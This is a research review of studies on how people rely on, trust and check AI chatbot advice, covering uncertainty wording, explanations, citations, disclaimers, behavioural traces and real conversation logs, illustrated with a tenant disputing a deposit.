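Suppose a right answer gains the tenant £60, a wrong one costs her £40, and avoiding an evening's reading is worth £20 to her. The last term is 20/100 = 0.20. If she would be right 85% of the time after reading the law, she should accept a chatbot's answer as long as the chatbot is right at least 65% of the time. If the gain and loss were ten times larger, the chatbot would have to be right at least 83% of the time.

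Holstein and colleagues call it over-reliance when someone accepts advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is, even if the effort she saves makes this rational. This definition suits an employer who wants accurate decisions and doesn't make the effort, but it seems harsh on a tenant who spends her own evening. They propose paying people for the effort. In an experiment, 180 people identified distorted images. When the AI's confidence was low, one group earned a bonus for right answers they had worked out themselves, which reduced over-reliance and improved results. A smaller bonus on every image led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy.

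The same reasoning shows which answers are worth checking. Suppose each right answer in the 100 decisions is worth £10 and a check always reveals the right answer. The table shows the average value of a check to someone who otherwise follows the rational strategy.

| Cases | Number | Mistakes without checking | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree | 60 | 10 | £1.67 |
| Disagree, high confidence | 28 | 3 | £1.07 |
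| Disagree, low confidence | 12 | 5 | £4.17 |

If a check costs £2, she should check only the 12 low-confidence disagreements, which raises her score from 82 to 87. Checking all 100 decisions would cost £200 and gain only £180. If a check costs £1.50, she should also check the 60 cases where she and the AI agree. Measures such as RAIR and RSR exclude those cases, even though a check is worth more there than in a disagreement where the AI's confidence is high.

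Research on automation needs a standard like this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system less than a "normative rate", which leads to failures. At £2 a check, that rate is 12 cases in 100, so someone who checks 12 isn't complacent even though 13 mistakes remain. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models deciding whether to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, six of the seven models paid for the test even though it cost more than it was worth.

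People seem to respond to both the effort of checking an AI's answer and the reward for being right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to pick the correct one of a maze's four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in hard ones, where it saved the most effort, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow and didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

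These results suggest that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking, though they don't show that people check the right amount. A maze is also unusually easy to check once someone has drawn the route. A quarter of the language model users interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the likely consequences of a mistake, and 11% said they never verified answers.

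Even a user who weighs these costs perfectly can make worse decisions with AI advice than without it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this for a model in which people get free advice and then choose how much more information to pay for. In their example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that it makes worse. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests she would otherwise have ordered. Her treatment decisions then get worse on average, even though she has balanced their quality against the cost of testing as well as possible. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of information costs, this can't happen when there are only two possibilities. Most reliance experiments use tasks with two possible answers, so they may miss this kind of harm.

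In the example, the doctor saves effort but the patient bears the mistake, and the same is true of lawyers and their clients. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires lawyers to verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, and allows less checking if earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A lawyer who handled the tenant's claim could therefore accept some answers unchecked, but not merely because checking would take her an evening.

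## How the wording and sources of an answer change trust and reliance

People who don't check an answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. A chatbot's reply about the deposit might begin with "I'm not sure, but", explain the law at length, list three websites, or end with a reminder to verify everything. Any of these could change how much the tenant trusts the reply, how likely she is to act on it, or both.

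The main experiments on these features used answers from models released in 2024 or earlier. Several also made half of the answers wrong, a much higher error rate than a user would expect from a current model on similar questions. The effects may well go in the same direction today, but researchers would need to measure their size again.

### Chatbot prose and search snippets

People may trust chatbots simply because they write well. In an experiment in January 2024, 199 Americans answered three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant gave half of them answers written by an early version of ChatGPT and the others snippets like those Google's search engine extracts from websites. Participants could agree with the assistant, disagree or decline to answer. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost five for a wrong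 one. After each question, they rated their trust on three items from the Jian scale.

On the first question, trust averaged 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's answers and 4.99 for the snippets. There was no clear difference between the two in overall trust, or in how often people followed the advice on any of the three questions. Trust was lower after a mistake. By the third question, it averaged 4.20 among people who had learned that the second answer was wrong and 4.66 among those who had learned that it was right.

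This suggests that the model's style did not inflate trust or reliance, but snippets are also fluent prose, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of fluency itself. Participants did not know which kind of AI had supplied the answers, so the reputation of chatbots could not affect them. With about 100 people in each group and only three questions, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

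### Expressions of uncertainty

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what happens when an AI's answers contain expressions of doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One of the four groups had no AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong.

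For two of these groups, the researchers added expressions of doubt to a random half of the answers. One group saw first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers measured reliance as the share of participants' final answers that matched the AI's. They measured trust with two scales adapted from McKnight's work, one for trusting beliefs and one for trusting intentions.

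| | No AI | AI, no doubt added | Impersonal doubt | First-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Trusting beliefs (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Trusting intentions (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.

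First-person doubt clearly lowered agreement and raised accuracy, compared with answers that had no added doubt. Impersonal doubt moved both in the same direction, but by less, and those differences could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, agreement differed by less than three percentage points and only trusting intentions clearly differed, so the results don't show that first-person wording is better at reducing reliance.

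With first-person wording, people relied on the AI less, in that they agreed with it less. They were also less inclined to use it, but they rated its competence and honesty about the same. Trust therefore fell along with reliance if measured by people's intention to use the AI, but not if measured by their beliefs about its competence and honesty.

The two wordings may also affect people differently. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the answers without added doubt and 70.9% of those with it. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" makes them warier of that particular answer. Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% in the impersonal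 group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. If this is right, impersonal wording would be more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

The researchers added doubt to answers at random, so it was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Yet it seems to have helped people catch mistakes. With impersonal wording, added doubt increased rejections of wrong answers from 32.8% to 48.0%, but reduced acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. With first-person wording, rejections of wrong answers rose from 43.6% to 52.0%, and acceptance of right answers fell only from 92.2% to 89.2%. People in the first-person group reported searching the web more when an answer contained doubt, which may explain how an uninformative phrase could improve accuracy. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more.

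Over-reliance was still common. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without expressions of uncertainty answered correctly 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI.

Small differences in phrasing can also change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", and 88% with "I'm sure it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean nearly the same thing, so a company that changed one to the other might alter users' behaviour without intending to.

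### Politeness, subject and usual tone

The meaning of a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" also depends on what else the AI has said. Zhou and colleagues studied this with Rel-A.I., the trivia game in which players see the opening words of a reply but not the answer. They used openings that language models often produce and sorted them into strong ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") and weak ("I think it might be").

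Each person plays with two or more AI agents that differ in one respect. People vary in how convincing they find "I believe", and comparing each person's choices across agents removes much of that variation. After playing, participants rate from 1 to 5 how warm, competent and humanlike each agent was, and say whether they would work with it again. None of these answers fully measures trust, but perceived competence is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability.

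An early version of the Rel-A.I. paper, from 2024, describes in detail three experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants met two agents that answered the same geography questions. One agent used 10 strong and 20 moderate phrases, and the other used 20 moderate and 10 weak phrases.

| | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance after strong phrases | 95.2% | – |
| Reliance after moderate phrases | 52.4% | 57.4% |
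| Reliance after weak phrases | – | 9.6% |
| Perceived competence (1–5) | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would work with it again | 74% | 40% |

People thought the unconfident agent was less competent than the confident one, but they relied more on its moderate phrases, such as "I believe it's". Such a phrase probably sounds fairly assured from an agent that usually guesses, but hesitant from one that is usually certain. Averaged over all 30 answers, however, reliance was about 67% for the confident agent and 41% for the unconfident one, so overall reliance did follow perceived competence. The relationship between perceived competence and reliance can therefore depend on whether a study compares whole systems or the same sentence from different systems.

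In another experiment, one agent began half of its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!". On average, its warmth ratings were 33% higher and its competence ratings 8% higher than those of an otherwise identical agent, but reliance on it was only 1.7% higher. A researcher who had asked only about warmth would have greatly overestimated the effect on behaviour.

According to the published paper's abstract, polite openings had a much larger effect, making people rely on models 30% more. In the earlier version, Zhou and colleagues use 30% for the gap in reliance between people who differed in how competent they found the polite agent. If the published figure comes from the same comparison, it describes a correlation between perceived competence and reliance, not the average effect of a polite opening.

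The subject of the question affected reliance more consistently. After the same moderate phrases, people relied on 58.5% of answers about college mathematics and 49.6% of answers about law. After weak phrases, the rates were 14.6% and 7.3%. So the tenant might dismiss a tentative answer about tenancy law but accept an equally tentative calculation of how much her landlord owes her.

### Explanations and sources

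Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now add links to sources. To separate the effects of explanations and links, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Its explanations came from GPT-4o and its links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

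Half of Theta's answers were right. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four formats: alone, with an explanation, with sources, and with both. The researchers measured reliance as agreement with Theta's answer. They did not use a trust scale, but they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own final answer and how well Theta's reply justified its answer.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
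|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Justification rating, wrong answers | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Confidence, wrong answers | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

When people saw only Theta's answers, they agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

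Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also raised confidence and ratings of the justification. If these ratings roughly indicate trust, then trust and reliance rose together, including when the answer was wrong.

Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, with strong statistical evidence for the difference (p = 0.002). For wrong answers, agreement fell by ten percentage points, yet ratings of the justification rose from 2.81 to 3.90. Confidence also rose, but this is easier to explain because it concerns the person's own final answer. Someone who has used a source to reject Theta's answer has good reason to feel surer of their own.

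The links all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Broken or misleading links would presumably have helped less, or even done harm. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link.

Which format is best depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, a person's expected accuracy is:

p × agreement with right answers + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

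The table applies this to the results of Kim and colleagues, assuming that people would behave in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

When the AI is right 50% of the time, people do best with sources alone, but above about 57% they do better with both. At 90%, people do much worse with any of the four formats than they would by accepting every answer. Features that reduce over-reliance in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong could therefore make people less accurate with a better model.

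Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The reply about Brazil included the claim that over two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations, agreeing with 69.7% of them compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. They also rated the justification lower, at 5.13 compared with 5.59.

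The researchers did not plan these contradictions, which appeared in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, so something else about those questions could have made people more sceptical. The ratings are still surprisingly high for explanations that undermine their own conclusions, which suggests that many people did not notice the contradictions.

### Citations and what happens when people check them

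Sources could also raise trust without anyone reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and participants saw them with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant citations, while others got citations picked at random from those for other participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The experiment did not measure reliance, so it cannot show whether people would have acted on the answers.

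Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. The gap between none and one is larger but still small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. It may also be less certain than it appears from the published statistics, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten.

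Ding and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

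The researchers also predicted that people who trusted an answer less would check its citations more, based on Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. They counted it as a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed the web address but not the page. People checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and those who checked more tended to report less trust.

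This correlation could arise because people who doubt an answer look at its source, or because looking at the source may make them doubt the answer, particularly if the address has nothing to do with the question. In the paper's abstract, Ding and colleagues write that trust decreased "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking was the cause. But when they compared ratings of the questions before and after a check, they found no clear change, even among people who had seen a random citation. Checking is therefore less likely to have damaged trust in the chatbot generally, though it could still have lowered trust in the answer that people checked.

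In the Theta experiment, relevant sources helped people reject wrong answers, which suggests that the relevance of citations matters and that checking them is useful. A company that measured only trust might conclude the opposite from the experiment just described, that any citation will do and that it should discourage checking. To test this, researchers could combine the two designs, giving people relevant or random citations for right and wrong answers and measuring both trust and agreement.

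### Warnings and friction

Instead of changing the evidence for an answer, designers can warn people about it or make it harder to accept. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to do this with 400 people, of whom they analysed 397. Each participant answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The experiment used a sequential protocol, with advice from GPT-4o and a small bonus for right answers. One group saw the advice unchanged. For the other groups, the researchers altered it in one of three ways:

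- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out.

The highlighting is an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. A word can have a low probability because there are several ways to phrase the same thing, even if the claim is certainly true.

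Bo and colleagues measured reliance with RSR and a version of RAIR. On the logic questions, they also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, so their RSR differs slightly from Schemmer and colleagues'. They then divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people did not distinguish between the two. The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last two columns give two signal detection measures calculated from the published rates, d′ for how well people told right advice from wrong and c for their tendency to reject advice.

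| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both clearly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice, and neither ratio clearly improved. With highlighting, d′ hardly changed while c rose, which suggests that people became more cautious without judging the advice much better. The ratio can be misleading here because greater caution alone can raise it. If people who saw the unchanged advice had become more cautious but kept a d′ of 0.26, their ratio could have risen from 1.17 to about 1.29.

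Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio. The evidence is not strong (p = 0.04), because the researchers tested several measures for three designs without correcting for the number of tests. It is also unclear how the same general warning on every answer would help people recognise which ones were wrong. Perhaps it made them compare the reasoning with their own, since they had already attempted the question.

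With the jars, however, none of the three designs clearly improved the ratio, whether the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance or only near-total adoption. When any movement counted, leaving out the final step of the calculation reduced reliance on harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

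At the end of the experiment, participants rated how accurate and helpful the advice was and whether it had made them more confident, but they did not complete a trust scale. Highlighting lowered all three ratings, in line with the lower reliance on the logic questions. The other two designs lowered helpfulness ratings but did not clearly lower accuracy ratings. People who saw the disclaimer appear to have used the advice better on the logic questions, even though they found it less helpful. A company that chose between designs by user ratings alone would probably have kept the unchanged advice.

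People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, confidence across all four groups rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer helped somewhat. Among people who saw it and switched to the AI's answer, confidence rose less when the switch was a mistake.

Bo and colleagues caution that a fixed disclaimer may stop working as people learn to ignore it. Their participants saw it only four times, but a daily chatbot user might see it thousands of times a year.

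## Measuring reliance and checking during conversations

In the experiments described so far, people mostly saw one piece of advice per question and accepted or rejected it. In a conversation, though, the tenant might ask whether her landlord can keep the deposit, mention that the paint was eight years old, ask for a letter, object to its tone, and finally send two of its four paragraphs. It is hard to count the pieces of advice she received, let alone work out what share she accepted.

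### Why accept-or-reject measures fit chat poorly

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) name three features of language models that make the older measures hard to apply. One is that people use them interactively. The switch fraction needs a first opinion that the person formed alone, but the tenant may never have had one, and by her fifth message the chatbot's first four replies have already influenced her view. The replies can also influence which questions she thinks to ask.

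*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical experiment with 1,298 people. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. The gap shows how much can go wrong in the exchange between a person and a model. To calculate an over-reliance rate, a researcher would need to know what answers each person received from the chatbot, which depended partly on the information that person had given it.

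The other two features are that the output is complex text, which people can accept in part, and that people use the models for almost anything, including questions with no agreed right answer. The tenant may accept the chatbot's account of the law but ignore its recommendation to sue, or she may sue for her own reasons.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people adopt, for example by counting words or suggestions. This suits writing and coding, but a word count doesn't reflect importance, and one wrong deadline can matter more than three harmless paragraphs. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so people over-rely on a model if they rely on it and don't get the result they wanted. By this definition, the tenant over-relies if she follows accurate advice and loses because the judge misreads her lease. The definition can't distinguish poor judgment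 from bad luck, a weakness Fok and Weld also saw in outcome-graded reliance.

Their third suggestion is to record more of what people do, such as whether they open sources or ask follow-up questions. Most research on over-reliance still looks mainly at task results, but some studies have begun to record behaviour during the task.

### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from scepticism and verification, which studies often conflate with it. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and people can attempt this without finding the error. The tenant might doubt the deadline a chatbot gave her and look it up on a website that repeats the mistake. She would then still rely on the wrong date and miss the real deadline.

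They classify all 18 studies in their review as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Researchers therefore often infer from lower reliance on the AI that people became more sceptical.

That inference is risky, because scepticism and reliance can change independently. In one study in the review, a message discrediting AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written. A researcher who measured only scepticism would have concluded that the message worked. In another study, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Without a measure of scepticism, we cannot tell whether the students ignored the warning or took it seriously but had no easy way to check the advice.

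More specific information seems to work better. In a study with three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues also note that no study in the review compared riskier topics with safer ones in the same experiment, so nobody has shown that people check an answer about medicine more carefully than one about films.

### Traces of over-reliance on the screen

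Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and planted errors in its replies:

- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and defended it, for example by claiming that matches are crucial on the moon.
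- Participants summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had said particulates.
- Participants planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions included 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city.

The over-reliance score for the summary and the trip was the share of planted errors left in the person's final answer. For the quiz, it was how much further people's rankings were from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it.

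A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting, switching between pages, and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and trained a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers. An algorithm then grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 clusters whose average over-reliance score held up in data they had set aside. In 18 of those, the score was significantly high or low. They read typical windows from these clusters and described five patterns.

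| Behaviour | Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1–3 times and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | Summary, trip | No matching pattern | Scrolled through the task carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Went back to its reply for each item | Read its reply, then ranked several items alone |
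| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and copied or pasted a long text | Moved to particular words and edited them |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | Paused for a long time, then wrote and revised a question to the chatbot | No matching pattern |

In the last pattern, nine people questioned the chatbot about its answer, asking things like "But there is no air on the moon?" Liu and colleagues had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, so asking it could not help, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". A researcher who counted follow-up questions as checking would have scored these people as careful.

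The link between pasting and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance is scored. The score counts the errors that remain, and anyone who pastes a whole reply also pastes its errors. If the chatbot were nearly always right, pasting whole replies might be a sensible way to save time. The quiz has a similar problem, because the chatbot's ranking was always wrong and people could only gain by ignoring it.

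Each window was also assigned the person's score for the whole task, so the clusters show what people with high scores tended to do at some point, but can't show that they accepted an error at that moment. Some patterns are based on very few people, such as the seven who kept going back to the chatbot in the quiz.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure and low motivation could produce the same behaviour. They had set the 15-minute limits so that people would need the chatbot's help. They also say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour. Still, they suggest software could offer help when it detects these patterns, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a lot of text.

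### Who checks a chatbot's answers

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people checked an answer with the chatbot that had given it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied whether people look elsewhere when they easily can. It gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links. The answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. A wrong answer to the man-eater question, for instance, might name a mosquito instead of a tigress. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button for a web search, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

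Most people either always checked or never did: 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. The question made almost no difference to whether people checked, and they were as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites or other AI tools, and more likely to message the chatbot they were using. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of prior trust, but they asked about trust after the task, when anyone who had checked all six answers had probably just found several mistakes. Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

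Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not predict whether people checked. But people more familiar with these terms gave more right answers when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they knew more about chatbots and were better at weighing what they found.

The number of ordinary websites people opened had no detectable link to whether they answered correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had taken the wrong answer options from misleading search results, so a quick search to check an answer could easily have confirmed a mistake. The extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they read there.

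Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally used more AI tools answered more questions correctly, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used more tools than usual. They suggest checking one AI with another, but their analysis gives little reason to think that using more tools improved accuracy. People who are good at this kind of task may tend to use more AI tools.

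The experiment also tested warmth by giving half of the participants a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" and the other half a neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03), after accounting for trust and several other differences. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their choices, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt.

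Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. But the odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were also nearly twice as high when it was right, with slightly weaker evidence (p = 0.06). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree whatever the answer, which would help them if the chatbot is usually right and hurt them if it is often wrong.

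### Scrutiny in real conversations

All of these participants knew they were in a study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead used real conversations from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the paper used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to their release. Biswas and Lin paired each AI answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

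A language model then labelled each pair. In 368,644 of them, the AI had made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user had responded to it in one of three ways:

- Checking means asking for support or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- Challenging means saying that the answer is wrong or offering a correction.
- Accepting means carrying on without doing either.

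Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, a share Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. To test the labels, one person reviewed a sample without seeing the labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. If all the disputed acceptances were checks or challenges, the true rate could be close to 40%. Nobody has measured how often two people would agree on the labels.

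Several features of an answer made users more likely to check or challenge it. For each feature, the table shows how many times higher the ratio of checks (or challenges) to acceptances was when an answer had that feature, after adjusting for topic, AI model, answer length and other differences.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
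| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The wording may not have caused the scrutiny, since a chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, where users would have had doubts anyway. When people wanted technical help, however, they checked more but challenged less when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, perhaps because people are more likely to ask about a tentative diagnosis than to argue with it.

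None of these factors predicted individual reactions well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the features of the answer scored 0.551, and those based on the topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored 0.592.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the gap shrank to between −2.9 and 7.6 points, depending on the method.

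This resembles the split between people who always check and people who never do, but differences between users may not be the only cause. A conversation with many challenges may involve a sceptical user or a chatbot that keeps getting the same piece of code wrong. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their data can't distinguish these cases. Some users may also have wrongly challenged a correct answer and caused the chatbot to change it.

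### What a chat log leaves out

The largest omission from a chat log is checking done outside the chat. Yazan and colleagues recorded both messages to the chatbot and visits to other pages, so their figures indicate how much checking a chat log can leave out. The table, calculated from their published percentages, groups participants by what they did at least once during the six questions.

| | Opened another page | Opened no other page |
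|---|---|---|
| Messaged the chatbot | 25.7% | 14.6% |
| Never messaged it | 46.7% | 13.0% |

Nearly half of the participants looked elsewhere without writing to the chatbot. In a chat log, they would look the same as the 13% who did nothing. The experiment put a search button beside the chatbot, so chat logs may miss less checking in ordinary use, but people also check in ways that no browser extension records, such as asking a friend.

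Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found something similar when it asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they check Claude's work. They most often described using something outside the conversation, such as documents, tests, other people or another AI.

This makes another of the company's findings hard to interpret. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as an app or a document, with those in which it did not. Users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced an artifact. According to The Decoder, the study covered nearly 10,000 conversations, and users were also 3.7 points less likely to verify facts. Polished output may make people careless, but users can also test an app by opening it, and that test would not appear in the log.

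Logs also don't record silent rejection, such as when the tenant finds an answer absurd and closes the window without replying. Biswas and Lin had to exclude every answer without a reply, which includes the last answer in many conversations. The last answer may matter most, because people often stop once they have what they came for. If the tenant writes "Thanks, now make the letter shorter", the log shows that she accepted the draft, but not whether she sent it.

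### When not checking is reasonable

People who rarely check a chatbot's answers may have good reason to be confident, and nobody could check everything it tells them. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 7,587 messages in the WildChat collection, or about 16 per message. At a minute per claim, checking ten such messages would take more than two and a half hours, so people have to skip the checks that aren't worth the effort.

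Yazan and colleagues call it a clear case of over-reliance when people with high trust accept answers unchecked or check them only with the same chatbot. They designed their chatbot to be wrong half the time, and participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers had first planned to use questions that language models had previously got wrong, but found that newer models could answer most of them. Someone who used such models every day could reasonably have expected the chatbot to be right much more often than it was.

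Participants also had little to gain from searching. The study paid £12.50 an hour, plus £0.10 per question as a reward for accuracy. For someone who valued their time at the hourly rate, even a search that was certain to correct a wrong answer would have been worth only about 29 seconds.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that mistakes become harder to notice as models improve, because their wrong answers also become more convincing. This is a good reason to keep checking when a mistake would have serious consequences, but it doesn't imply any particular rate of checking overall, since a scrutiny rate of 28.7% might be far too high for recipe ideas and far too low for court deadlines.

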